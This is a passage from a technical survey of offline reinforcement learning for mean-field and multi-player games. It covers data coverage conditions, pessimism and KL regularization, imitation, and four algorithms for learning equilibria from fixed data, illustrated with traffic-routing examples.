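Data from one other population would distinguish these two games. At $p=0.8$, B costs 0.3 in game 1 and 0.2 in game 2. If the recorded costs are noisy, a population very close to the original is much less useful. At $p=0.89$ the two costs differ by only 0.01, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many observations as at $p=0.8$.

With more than two candidate games, she also needs an assumption about the shape of B's cost. If the cost is linear in $p$, its values at any two shares determine it, but if it can be any continuous function, its values at 0.9 and 0.8 do not determine its value at 0.3. An intermediate assumption is that crowding never lowers B's cost. B then costs at least 0.2 whenever $p$ is below 0.9, so the equilibrium lies between 0.2 and 0.9.

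As in the two-road game, data from the equilibrium, which is $p=0.55$ in game 1, would be enough without any such assumption. So a dataset does not have to include every population, but it helps greatly if it includes the equilibrium population.

### Coverage and pessimism

For a single decision-maker, theorists express this idea as a condition on coverage. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to state $s$ and action $a$, and $d^D(s,a)$ the share of the data with that state and action. The data cover an optimal policy $\pi^*$ if, for some constant $C$ and all $s$ and $a$,

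$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\le C\,d^D(s,a).$$

A smaller $C$ means better coverage. The learner does not need data on bad policies, provided that she uses *pessimism*, which means judging each policy by the lowest value $\underline J$ that is plausible given the data. Suppose a road took 30 minutes on average over a thousand recorded trips, and a lane took 20 minutes on its only recorded trip. A naive learner would choose the lane, while a pessimistic one would allow for the possibility that the single trip was lucky. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest pessimistic value, then

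$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \underline J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \underline J(\pi^*)\ =\ J(\pi^*)-w(\pi^*),$$

where $w(\pi^*)$ is the amount by which pessimism undervalues the optimal policy. It is small if the data cover that policy well, however uncertain the other policies are.

In a game, covering the solution is not enough, because an equilibrium is defined by comparison with deviations. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove this with a game in which player 1 chooses a row and wants a high payoff, and player 2 chooses a column and wants a low one. The data determine three of the four payoffs:

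| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | no data | 0.75 |

The only equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ if the missing payoff is 0 and $(a_2,b_2)$ if it is 1. In both cases, the data cover the equilibrium and lack only one deviation from it. Yet whatever strategies the learner chooses, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

Cui and Du therefore require *unilateral coverage*, which means the data must cover an equilibrium and every combination in which only one player deviates from it. If each player has ten actions and neither randomises at the equilibrium, the data must cover 19 of the 100 pairs of actions. They prove that a pessimistic algorithm then finds an equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ recorded games, and that no weaker coverage condition is enough for every game.

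In a mean-field game, the corresponding condition is that the data cover the equilibrium flow and every state and action a deviating player might reach within it. In game 1, a record from $p=0.55$ with some drivers on each route would satisfy this condition. The record from $p=0.9$ does not, although it covers both routes.

The ratio of probabilities in the single-agent condition is a poor measure of how far this record falls short. If the population distribution counts as part of the state, all the data are at $p=0.9$ and the equilibrium is at $p=0.55$, so no finite $C$ exists. No finite $C$ would exist for data from $p=0.56$ either, even though they would be almost as good as data from the equilibrium. Makkar and colleagues point out that two population flows can fail to overlap in this sense even when a model learned from one predicts the other correctly. A useful condition for mean-field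 games therefore has to measure how well the models that fit the recorded flows predict values in new flows.

### Covering fewer deviations

Cui and Du's necessity result is about the worst case, and many games require less. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) combine pessimism with optimism. For each candidate policy, their algorithm calculates the highest plausible value of any deviation and subtracts the lowest plausible value of the candidate. This gives an upper bound on what a player could gain by deviating, and the algorithm chooses the candidate with the smallest bound.

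In the two-route example, for shares $p$ between 0.2 and 0.9, the drivers' average cost might be as high as $p^2+(1-p)(1.1-p)$, while a deviating driver's cost might be as low as 0.2. Exploitability is therefore at most the difference, $2p^2-2.1p+0.9$, which is smallest at $p=0.525$, where it is about 0.35. The actual exploitability at this share is 0.02 in game 1 and 0.17 in game 2. The learner still does not know which game she is in, but she can tell from the bound of 0.35 that the data may not be good enough.

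The guarantee no longer requires data on every deviation, only on a policy close to equilibrium and, for each player, one sufficiently good response to it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the saving with a game in which each player has three actions and loses 0.25 by deviating from the equilibrium. Suppose half the data come from the equilibrium pair and 0.1% from each of the four deviations. To bring the possible gain from deviating below 0.01, the bound based on unilateral coverage requires on the order of ten million records. But a few thousand are enough to show that the deviations are bad, after which their payoffs don't need to be estimated more precisely. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound requires on the order of 20,000 records.

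Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, object that unilateral coverage is circular, because a learner has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data cover it. This criticism is fair if the learner must verify the condition in advance. It has less force against the method that combines optimism and pessimism, because the learner can calculate the bound on exploitability without knowing the equilibrium. However, the bound is valid only if the models the learner considers include an adequate description of the true game.

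### Staying close to a known policy

Several papers in 2026 replace pessimism with a penalty for departing from a known *reference policy*, such as the one that produced the data. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $1/\eta$, a player's best response is

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta Q(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ against the other players. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, describe this as implicit pessimism, because an action that the reference policy almost never takes stays rare even if the learner overestimates its value. How rare depends on $\eta$. Suppose the reference probability is 0.1% and the learner overestimates the action by 1, while all actions are in fact equally good. The new probability is 0.27% for $\eta=1$, but 96% for $\eta=10$.

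The penalty also makes the player's loss shrink faster as data accumulate. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) shows that a player who uses $\pi$ instead of her best response $\pi^\dagger$ loses exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\dagger)/\eta$. If her estimates of $Q$ are wrong by at most $\delta$, the exponents are wrong by at most $\eta\delta$, and the divergence is at most $(\eta\delta)^2/2$. Against fixed opponents she therefore loses at most $\eta\delta^2/2$. Since $\delta$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, the loss is of order $1/n$. The paper extends this rate to the equilibrium of a one-step game, and Chen and colleagues extend it to games with several steps. Both results assume unilateral coverage.

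The faster rate applies to the game with the penalty, whose equilibrium is biased, as in the roadworks example. Using the recorded 90% as the reference policy in the two-route example gives these shares on route A:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta=1$ | 84% | 83% |
| $\eta=20$ | 60% | 34% |
| No penalty | 55% | 20% |

With $\eta=1$ the penalty keeps the learner close to the record in both games, so she hardly needs to know which one she is in, but a driver could still save about 0.5 by deviating. With $\eta=20$ each answer is within about 0.05 of equilibrium in its own game, but the two answers are far apart, so she again needs to know which game she is in.

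Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, also use the reference policy to avoid the circularity. They need data in which one player deviates while all the others follow the reference policy, which is known. The record from $p=0.9$ has this property. However, their error bound for $m$ players contains the factor $e^{\eta m}$, which accounts for how much more likely a combination of actions can be in equilibrium than under the reference policy. With $\eta=1$, this factor is about 7 for two players and $2.7\times10^{43}$ for a hundred. A bound of this form is useful for a few players but not meaningful in the mean-field limit.

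### Copying a population in equilibrium

If the recorded players were already in equilibrium, the learner might simply copy them. She then does not need to know their rewards. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games*, study what happens when a whole population adopts the copied policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the copying error, which is the sum of the differences between the learned and the true action probabilities, averaged over the states that the original players visit, at the time step where this average is largest. If the crowd affects only rewards, the exploitability of the copied policy over $H$ steps is at most

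$$H^2(r_{\max}+2L_r)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\max}$ bounds the rewards and $L_r$ measures their sensitivity to the population distribution. The single-agent bound also grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If the crowd affects transitions too, with sensitivity $L_P$, the bound becomes

$$\Big(H^2r_{\max}+2(1+L_P)^H\,\frac{L_r+r_{\max}}{L_P^2}\Big)\varepsilon .$$

For $H=20$ and all constants equal to 1, the bounds are $1{,}200\,\varepsilon$ and about 4.2 million times $\varepsilon$. Ramponi and colleagues did not know whether the exponential growth could be avoided.

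They illustrate the danger with a game that has a good state and a bad state. Everyone starts in the good state, and a player who chooses the wrong action falls into the bad state permanently. Players who choose the right action can also fall, with a probability proportional to the share of the population that has already fallen. Suppose this probability equals that share, and imitators choose the wrong action with probability 0.001 at each step. The share still in the good state after $n$ steps is then $0.999^{\,2^n-1}$. After 12 steps, 98% of the population has fallen, compared with 1.2% if fallen players had no effect on the others.

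Ramponi and colleagues treat the resulting loss as the policy's exploitability, but it does not fit their own definition. Even a player who never made a mistake would lose reward because of the crowd. Over 20 steps, imitators earn on average 10.4 fewer units of reward than the original players, but a single player could gain only about 0.04 by deviating.

The exploitability also becomes large if players make one more choice after the twelfth step. They choose between two exits. The first gives a reward equal to the share of the population still in the good state, and the second gives a reward equal to the share in the bad state. The original players all take the first exit and receive 1. Imitators who copy this choice receive 0.02, while a player who took the second exit would receive 0.98. A copying error of 0.002 can therefore lead to an exploitability of about 0.97 after only 12 steps,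 and each further step roughly halves the error needed to reach the same exploitability. So for some games, exponential growth with the number of steps is unavoidable when the learner controls only this copying error.

Ramponi and colleagues obtain a bound that grows only as $H^2$ by controlling a different error, the difference between the states and actions of the original population and those of a population in which everyone uses the learned policy. For the constants above, the bound is 1,260 times this error. But to measure the error, the learner has to observe the population that her policy creates, or know the dynamics well enough to calculate it, so recordings of the original players alone are not enough.

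*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends these results to populations that face common shocks. A single imitator among the original players loses at most $H^2r_{\max}\varepsilon$, even if rewards and transitions change abruptly with the population distribution, because she does not affect the population flow. If everyone imitates, the flow changes and the bound is again exponential.

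Mean-field games are in one respect easier to imitate than games with few players. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) construct a two-player game with three states in which player 2 decides whether play moves to the second state or the third. In equilibrium she never chooses the third, so the data do not show how player 1 should play there. If player 1 has learned only from these data, player 2 can move play to the third state and exploit player 1. No amount of equilibrium data prevents this, but a learner who can ask the expert what to do in new states can avoid it. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) shows that a similar difficulty remains even if the learner knows the transition probabilities. In a mean-field game, one player cannot change the population's distribution, so if a population exactly copies an equilibrium policy in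 the states it visits, it reproduces the equilibrium flow and nobody can gain by deviating.

### How much can structure replace data?

The examples of failure allow the unknown parts of a game to be almost anything that fits the data, but a modeller often knows more. Suppose she knows how rewards depend on the population, and the population does not affect transitions. She can then learn the transition probabilities from data on any population that covers the relevant states and actions. With these, she can calculate the population flow under a new policy and evaluate the rewards along it, even if that policy changes the population. If the population also affects transitions in an unknown way, she cannot predict the new flow, and knowing the rewards is not enough.

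Structure can also reduce the number of populations that the data must include. Makkar and colleagues' routing game has 25 origin-destination pairs with 16 routes each, so it takes 400 shares to describe the population fully. But travel times depend only on the traffic on 56 road segments, so a policy that nobody has used may still put an amount of traffic on each segment that is already in the data. Each segment's delay is a quadratic function of its traffic, so if the data include delays for each segment, observations at three different amounts of traffic determine the whole curve.

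A similar approach can weaken the data requirement in games with few players. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) assumes that a limited set of features describes states and actions. The data then have to cover the relevant combinations of features, which is never a stronger requirement than covering the states and actions themselves.

This is the best reason to expect that learning from fixed data can succeed, but the data still need variation. The two-route game depends on the population through a single number, and a record with only one value of that number fits two different equilibria. The learner also cannot choose the right structure from the data alone. The assumption that B's cost is constant fits the record perfectly, yet it leads to an exploitability of 0.56 in game 1. Justifying a structural assumption takes other evidence, such as measurements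 of the road's capacity or a day on which the city diverts some of the traffic. Makkar and colleagues leave open what the weakest sufficient coverage condition is for mean-field games.

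## Algorithms that learn from fixed data, and their results

The same dataset may fit several games, so every algorithm that learns from fixed data has to add assumptions. Four methods published between 2021 and 2026 make different assumptions. Two of them appeared before Li and colleagues wrote that mean-field games do not address fixed data.

### Comparing populations with kernels

The earliest of the four is SAFARI, which Minshuo Chen and others published in 2021. Brunnbauer and colleagues, who knew of no other earlier method designed for this setting, describe it as a combination of kernel embeddings and cautious value iteration. A *kernel* $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two states are. It might be close to 1 for two neighbouring positions on a road and close to 0 for distant ones. The *embedding* of a population distribution $\mu$ is the function

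$$\phi_\mu(x)=\int k(x,y)\,d\mu(y),$$

which is roughly the density of people around $x$, averaged over a short distance. If every car moves forward by two metres, the embedding hardly changes, so a learner can use what she knows about one crowd to predict what would happen in the other.

SAFARI then calculates values backward from the last step and lowers those that the data leave uncertain. Single-agent methods use the same pessimism, but SAFARI applies it to populations as well as to states and actions. This favours policies whose populations resemble those in the data.

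SAFARI has performance bounds that depend on the dataset, but they do not bound exploitability, because the method is not designed to find a Nash equilibrium. A policy can have a high value and still be far from equilibrium, as the planner's policy is in the two-road game.

The method also needs a lot of memory because it has to invert a matrix with one entry for every pair of data points. If every transition counts as a data point, 100,000 episodes of 40 steps would produce a matrix with $1.6\times10^{13}$ entries, which would take up about 128 terabytes.

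### Reweighting recorded transitions

Brunnbauer and colleagues do look for an equilibrium. Their algorithm, Off-MMD, is a version of online mirror descent in which calculations from the dataset replace all the steps that needed new data:

1. Estimate the flow $\mu^k$ that would result if everyone used the current policy $\pi^k$.
2. Replace each recorded reward with $r(s,a,\mu^k_t)$, the reward for the same state and action in the new flow.
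3. Fit a neural network to the action values on the recorded transitions, with a penalty on values that the data do not support.
4. Take the softmax of these values as the next policy.

The first step uses *importance weighting*. Suppose the dataset contains $n$ transitions at time $t$, from state $s^i$ with action $a^i$ to state $z^i$. Let $\hat d_t(s)$ be the share of them that start in state $s$, and let $\pi_\beta$ be the policy that produced the data. The estimate for the next time step is

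$$\hat\mu_{t+1}(s')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\hat\mu_t(s^i)}{\hat d_t(s^i)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a^i\mid s^i)}{\pi_\beta(a^i\mid s^i)}\,\mathbf 1[z^i=s'] .$$

For example, suppose the record contains 1,000 drivers at a fork. Of these, 800 took the motorway and 600 of them had crossed a bridge by the next time step. The other 200 took the back road, and 50 of them had crossed it. Under a new policy that splits drivers evenly, each motorway driver in the record gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each back-road driver a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The estimated share across the bridge is

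$$\frac{600\times0.625+50\times2.5}{1000}=50\%,$$

compared with 65% in the record.

Off-MMD uses only one action ratio at a time and recalculates the population after each step, so its estimation error grows only polynomially with the horizon. A cruder method would weight each whole trajectory by the product of its action ratios. If the ratio were 1.25 at each of 40 steps, a trajectory would have a weight of more than 7,500, and a few such trajectories would dominate the estimate.

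Brunnbauer and colleagues present this as an alternative to learning a model of the transitions. But the two approaches are identical if the states fit in a table and the learner estimates $\pi_\beta$ from the recorded frequencies at each time step. The weights then cancel, leaving the usual forward recursion for the population, with each transition probability replaced by its recorded frequency. In the example, 75% of motorway drivers and 25% of back-road drivers cross the bridge, so if drivers split evenly between the two roads, 50% of them cross it.

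This also shows why the algorithm requires that the population not affect transitions, a requirement Brunnbauer and colleagues list as its main limitation. With fewer cars on the motorway, more than 75% of its drivers might reach the bridge in time. The estimate would then be wrong no matter how many records the learner had.

The algorithm also needs the reward function. In one of the test games, a player's reward is $-\log\mu_t(s)$, which is lower in more crowded places. A grid cell that held 1% of the recorded population gave a reward of 4.6. If the new policy would put 10% of the population there, the reward would fall to 2.3, and the algorithm needs the formula to calculate this new value.

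The penalty in the third step comes from *conservative Q-learning*, a method for single-agent problems. It adds

$$\eta\;\mathbb E\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

to the squared error in the Bellman equation, where the average runs over the recorded states and actions. The first term is close to the highest action value in the state. Suppose the recorded action has a value of 5 and an action that nobody tried has an estimated value of 8. The expression in brackets is then about 3.05. If the estimate for the untried action fell to 4, it would be only 0.31. Training therefore lowers the values of untried actions unless the Bellman equation gives a strong reason to keep them high.

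### What the grid experiments measured

Brunnbauer and colleagues tested Off-MMD on a grid with four rooms connected by narrow corridors. All players start in the upper left corner and have 40 steps. There are two tasks: spreading out over all the rooms, and reaching the lower right corner while avoiding crowds, with a larger penalty for moving where the crowd is dense. Each task had three datasets of 100,000 episodes, one from a fully trained policy, one from a partly trained policy and one from a policy that chose actions at random. The researchers used the true model to compute the exploitability of the learned policies.

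Off-MMD came close to the online algorithm on both tasks when it learned from either trained policy's data. With random data, it failed to spread players evenly on the first task, because players who move at random rarely reach the lower right room within 40 steps. It did reasonably well with random data on the second task, and Brunnbauer and colleagues suggest that the reward for getting closer to the target made up for the missing data.

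They then drew 100 smaller datasets from the three for the second task, with between 1,000 and 100,000 episodes each. For each, they measured coverage, the share of all state–action pairs that occur at least once, and trajectory quality, the average reward of the recorded players. Coverage predicted exploitability well. Quality was a weaker predictor except at the extremes, which makes sense because a player's reward in a game depends on what everyone else is doing. But part of the effect of coverage may come from dataset size, because larger datasets also contain more distinct pairs.

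Without the penalty, exploitability oscillated from round to round and sometimes diverged. The algorithm reached its best final results with $\eta=2$. Stronger penalties made it less sensitive to coverage but reduced its best accuracy.

This notion of coverage includes states and actions but not populations, which is enough here because the learner knows the reward function and the crowd doesn't affect transitions. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm works when states and actions are missing from the data, but they don't test it on problems like the two-route example, where the missing data concerned other populations.

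### Generating trajectories by diffusion

Mean-Field Diffuser, published by Li and colleagues in May 2026, instead generates complete plans of a player's states and actions over the next $H$ steps. It uses *diffusion models*, which are also common in image generation. During training, the computer adds more and more random noise to recorded trajectories, and a neural network learns to remove it. The network estimates the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the score at $x$ is $(m-x)/v$, which points towards the mean. To produce new trajectories that resemble the recorded ones, the method starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves in the direction of the score, adding a little fresh noise each time.

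The network plans for a population by adding a term that depends on a player's own noisy trajectory to an average of that trajectory's interactions with everyone else's. Generating ten thousand interacting trajectories from the start would be slow, so the method begins with about $\sqrt N$ of them, or 100, and splits them into more as the noise decreases. Propagation of chaos justifies this, because a small group of nearly independent players can represent the whole population. Each player carries out only the first action of its plan and then plans again.

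A copy of recorded play would be no better than the original, so the training also favours trajectories with high returns. If $p(\tau\mid\mu)$ is the density of trajectory $\tau$ in the data and $R(\tau;\mu)$ its return when the population follows $\mu$, the target is

$$p^*(\tau\mid\mu)\ \propto\ p(\tau\mid\mu)\,e^{R(\tau;\mu)/\alpha}.$$

Suppose two plans are equally common in the data and have returns of 1 and 2. The better plan gets a probability of 73% when the temperature $\alpha$ is 1, and 98% when $\alpha$ is 0.25. A plan that never occurs in the data still has a probability of zero, so this target stays close to recorded behaviour in the same way as a penalty for leaving a reference policy.

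Li and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. In the Ising model, agents on a grid each choose one of two directions and earn rewards for matching their neighbours. In Battle, two teams fight on a grid. In Gaussian Squeeze, agents try to bring the sum of their actions close to a target. Each benchmark had four datasets of different quality, each with 1,000 episodes.

With 1,000 agents, Mean-Field Diffuser had the best return of ten methods in 10 of the 12 settings. On medium-quality data, it beat the next best method by 7.4 points in Battle, 4.3 in Gaussian Squeeze and 3.3 in the Ising model, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The two exceptions were on expert data, where it was 0.8 points behind. With 10,000 agents, it led in 11 of the 12 settings. Returns fell by 25 points on average when Li and colleagues removed the interaction between trajectories,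 so modelling the population helps.

### Average welfare or equilibrium?

Their theory consists mainly of two bounds. The first compares the average return per player with that of the best common policy $\pi^*$, which is the planner's policy. Combining the two terms for errors in the score, it has the form

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ E_{\text{score}}+C\,\frac{r_{\max}H^2L_{\text{eff}}}{\sqrt N}+C'\,\varepsilon_{\text{shift}} .$$

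The middle term is the error from replacing $N$ players with a mean field, and the last term depends on how far the data are from the target policy. The second bound limits exploitability and has almost the same terms, plus a bias that arises because the policy randomises.

The middle term grows only as $H^2$ because Li and colleagues assume that $L_{\text{eff}}H$ stays below a constant. $L_{\text{eff}}$ limits how much the denoising process can magnify a difference between trajectories. The proof also uses it to limit how fast errors grow from one step of the game to the next, but that growth depends on the game. A game can double small imbalances at every step even when the denoising process is smooth. On two of the benchmarks, the error did grow roughly as $H^2$ for planning horizons between 25 and 100 steps.

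A more basic problem is that the two bounds guarantee different things. Suppose each resident of a town chooses a distance $a$ to drive. The trip gives her a reward of $a-a^2/2$, and fumes reduce it by the average distance that residents drive. In a large population, her best choice is $a=1$ whatever the others do, so in equilibrium everyone drives that far and has a reward of $-\tfrac12$. A planner would choose $a=0$ for everyone, which gives each resident a reward of 0, but any one of them could then gain $\tfrac12$ by driving a distance of 1.

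If the other error terms were zero and the population very large, the first bound would imply that the learned policy is the planner's choice, and the second that it is an equilibrium, but no policy in this game is both. So either the error terms cannot all be zero at once or one of the bounds does not hold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two goals generally differ, and they bound the difference under a strong form of Lasry–Lions monotonicity. Yet they state that their exploitability bound does not require monotonicity.

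The training target leaves it unclear which goal the method optimises. Li and colleagues describe the aim as average welfare, but the target uses a single player's return, with the population held fixed. In the example, this favours driving, because a resident's own return does not include the harm her fumes do to others. The target is therefore closer to individual incentives than to the planner's goal.

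The benchmarks also don't distinguish well between the two goals. In Gaussian Squeeze, all agents receive the same reward, so what is best for the group is also an equilibrium. If that reward depends smoothly on the average action, every policy is an equilibrium in the limit of infinitely many agents, as with the residents who sweep the pavement. In the Ising model, full agreement is best for everyone and is also an equilibrium. Low exploitability on these two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the method finds equilibria when the goals conflict.

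Li and colleagues measured exploitability by training three algorithms to find a profitable deviation and taking the largest gain. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because all three may miss the best deviation. They divided the measured values by $r_{\max}H/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With 10,000 agents, the results were below 0.02 on the Ising model and Gaussian Squeeze and below 0.05 on Battle.

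This scale is too coarse to be informative for Battle. With $r_{\max}=5$, $H=100$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the divisor is 50,000. Even if rewards ranged from $-5$ to 5, a player could gain at most about 634 in discounted reward over 100 steps, which is 0.013 on this scale. Over the full 1,000 steps of a game, the maximum is 0.02, so every policy would pass a threshold of 0.05. The returns are better evidence for the method than the exploitability figures, but they measure welfare rather than exploitability.

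### Does the shift term capture a new population?

Li and colleagues emphasise that $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ does not grow with the number of players. They define it as the *total variation distance* between the distributions of a single player's trajectory in the data and under the target policy. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Both distributions are averages over all the population flows that occur, and this averaging can hide the shift that matters in a game.

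Suppose the drivers in the two-road game all followed a common signal while the data were recorded. On a quarter of the mornings everyone took the motorway, and on the others everyone took the back road. Averaged over mornings, a driver took the motorway with probability 25%, just as under the planner's policy, so $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}=0$. But the data include no morning when a quarter of the drivers were on the motorway. Every recorded motorway trip took 60 minutes, whereas under the planner's policy it would take 30. The proof does not account for this difference because its formula for the reward depends only on the player's trajectory and omits the population.

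The same issue affects the training target, which uses returns from the recorded population and is therefore a softened best response to the old flow. In a record where 30% of drivers take the motorway every morning, the motorway is 8 minutes faster than the back road. With a temperature of 1 minute, the target would put 99.9% of drivers on the motorway, almost exactly as the first step of fixed-point iteration does.

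In practice the network also receives the generated population as an input, so it might correct the plan as the motorway fills up. This would require predicting travel times for populations not in the data, and the bounds have no separate term for errors in those predictions. The shift term is independent of $N$, so adding players does not reduce it.

### Learning what matters about the population

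Makkar and colleagues, writing in September 2026, address this kind of prediction directly. They assume that the population affects rewards and transitions only through a short list of numbers,

$$m_t=\sum_{x,a}\nu_t(x,a)\,f_t(x,a),$$

where $\nu_t(x,a)$ is the share of players in state $x$ who take action $a$. In a road network, $f_t(x,a)$ could mark the road segments on a driver's route, and $m_t$ would then be the traffic on each segment. The learner does not know $f_t$ and has to find it along with the rewards and transition probabilities.

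Her data consist of $n$ episodes, and the population may use a different policy in each. Each episode contains one player's full trajectory and rewards and, at each step, the states and actions of a sample of $K$ other players. She can use this sample to estimate $m_t$ for any candidate $f_t$.

The learner cannot just treat the summary $m_t$ as part of the state and learn action values $Q(x,a,m_t)$, because these also depend on the population's policy. A two-step game proves this. Everyone starts in the same place and chooses to go left or right, and the other players don't affect where a move leads. At the second step, a player on the left earns a reward equal to the share of the population there, and a player on the right earns nothing. The crowd has no effect at the first step, so $m_0=0$ in every case. If the population is about to go left, a player who goes left will earn 1, but if it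 is about to go right, she will earn 0. Her state, her action and the current summary are the same in both cases. The value of her action depends on the whole future path of the summary, so the learner has to predict that path separately for every population policy.

The algorithm does this with complete models of the game:

1. For each candidate model in a finite set $\Theta$, calculate how well it predicts the recorded transitions and rewards.
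2. Keep every model that fits almost as well as the best one.
3. For each population policy $\eta$, use every remaining model to predict the population flow, the value of $\eta$ and the value of every possible deviation.
4. Subtract the lowest value of $\eta$ from the highest value of any deviation, and choose the policy with the smallest difference.

As in Zhang and colleagues' method for games with a few players, this difference is an upper bound on exploitability if the true model is among those that remain. Unlike in that method, each model also predicts how the population would change.

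### A guarantee that depends on the data

If the constants in their assumptions do not depend on the horizon, Makkar and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the exploitability of the chosen policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\kappa}\;H^{3/2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Theta|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac1{\sqrt K}\right),$$

apart from any error in the optimisation. The first term in brackets is the usual error from having finitely many episodes. The second arises because the learner sees only a sample of each population. With $K=100$, an estimate of a 50% share on the motorway has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which corresponds to 2 minutes of travel time. With $K=10{,}000$ the error is ten times smaller. In the bound, extra episodes cannot make up for small samples. For $H=10$ and $K=1{,}000$, the second term contributes about 1 when $\kappa$ and the constants are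 ignored, out of a maximum total reward of 10.

The factor $\kappa$ measures how well the data cover the new situation. It compares a model's error in predicting a value for a new policy with its errors on the recorded data, and takes the worst case over the models that fit well. In the two-route example, suppose the only unknown is the cost of route B and every candidate is a straight line in the share $p$ on route A. Suppose also that half the observations of route B come from one recorded share and half from another. The largest possible ratio between the squared error at the equilibrium share $p=0.55$ and the average squared error on the data is then:

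| Recorded shares on route A | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|
| 0.9 only | infinite |
| 0.9 and 0.89 | about 4,800 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 37 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | about 1 |

All four datasets would fail a condition based on ratios of probabilities. The last three pass under this measure, which also shows how much better the last one is. The measure depends on the class of models, though. If the cost could be any continuous function of $p$, the ratio would be infinite in every row.

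The bound above uses the largest value of $\kappa$ over all deviations from an equilibrium. A sharper, *adaptive* version needs only what Zhang and colleagues require, which is data good enough to evaluate both some policy with low exploitability and one good response to it. If that response falls short of the best one under the optimistic estimates, the bound grows by the shortfall.

Two further assumptions limit the theorem's use. The first is that the true model is in the finite set $\Theta$. The second is that every transition probability changes continuously with the summary and is always either zero or above a fixed minimum. The second assumption implies that the crowd cannot change which next states are possible. For example, congestion can make a driver's reaching the next junction in time less likely, but not impossible.

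### The routing test

Makkar and colleagues acknowledge that the full algorithm is computationally intractable because it evaluates every policy against every deviation in every remaining model. They therefore tested only its central idea, learning the summary, on their one-step routing game with 400 state–action pairs and 56 road segments.

Makkar and colleagues trained six neural networks of about the same size to predict rewards. The first ignored the population. The second averaged simple descriptions of the sampled drivers and then processed the average. The third, which was the proposed network, processed each driver's description first and then averaged the results. The fourth received the shares of all 400 state–action pairs in the sample. The fifth received the traffic on the 56 segments as measured from the sample, and the sixth received the exact traffic, which no real learner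 would have. They then solved the game that each network implied and calculated the true exploitability of the solution.

The order of averaging matters because an average can lose information about which origin is paired with which junction. Suppose one driver goes from origin 1 through junction 1 and another from origin 2 through junction 2. If they swap junctions, the simple average stays the same because each origin and each junction is still used once, but the traffic is now on different road segments. A neural network that processes each route before averaging can distinguish the two cases.

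With 200,000 observations and 1,024 sampled drivers in each, the two networks given the segment traffic did best, followed by the proposed network, then the one that averaged first, then the one that did not use the population. The network that received all 400 shares did worse on average than the proposed one, although its input contained all the necessary information. When only one driver was sampled, the proposed network lost its advantage over the one that averaged first, as expected, because there was nothing to average.

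These results support learning a summary, with some reservations. Nearly all the networks were still improving when training stopped, so longer training could change the ranking, as Makkar and colleagues say of the network with 400 shares. The game has only one step, so there are no transitions to learn and no future path to predict. The data were also unusually varied, because each observation came from a new population with its own demand and routing policy, giving up to 200,000 populations. A city's records would contain far fewer populations, most of them similar.

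### The four methods side by side

| | SAFARI | Off-MMD | Mean-Field Diffuser | Makkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | High value | Equilibrium | High average return, with a claim of near-equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Reward function | Learned through values | Known | Learned through values | Learned |
| Can the crowd affect transitions? | Not stated in the account by Brunnbauer and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, but not which next states are possible |
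| How it predicts a new population | Similarity to recorded populations | Reweighted transitions | Interacting generated trajectories | A learned model and summary |
| Protection against missing data | Lower values where uncertain | Penalty on untried actions | Stays close to recorded trajectories | Optimistic and pessimistic values |
| Theory | Performance bound | Error bound for the flow estimate | Bounds on welfare and exploitability, with the problems above | Exploitability bound under adaptive coverage |
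| Main obstacle | Memory | Congestion that slows movement | Populations outside the data | Computing time |

For a city with commuting records, none of these algorithms is ready to use. Off-MMD is the most practical when its assumptions hold. They might hold for people choosing between beaches or restaurants, where a crowd makes a place less pleasant but hardly affects how people get there. On a road network, congestion changes how far drivers get in each time step, so Off-MMD would predict the wrong flow. The model of Makkar and colleagues fits traffic much better. A practical compromise would be to learn a similar summary and transition model from the records and run mirror descent inside it. Makkar and colleagues did this successfully for one step, but errors in the predicted flow could build up over a longer horizon.

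The experiments with the three later methods all used data from simulators, which made it possible to calculate or estimate exploitability in the true game. A city could do this only by persuading its commuters to adopt the new policy. The difference between optimistic and pessimistic values is the only measure here that a learner could, in principle, calculate from the records and trust as an upper bound, provided that the true model is among the candidates. An easier test would be to fit the model without the days with the most unusual traffic, such as public holidays or days with a closed bridge, and compare its predictions with what happened on those days.
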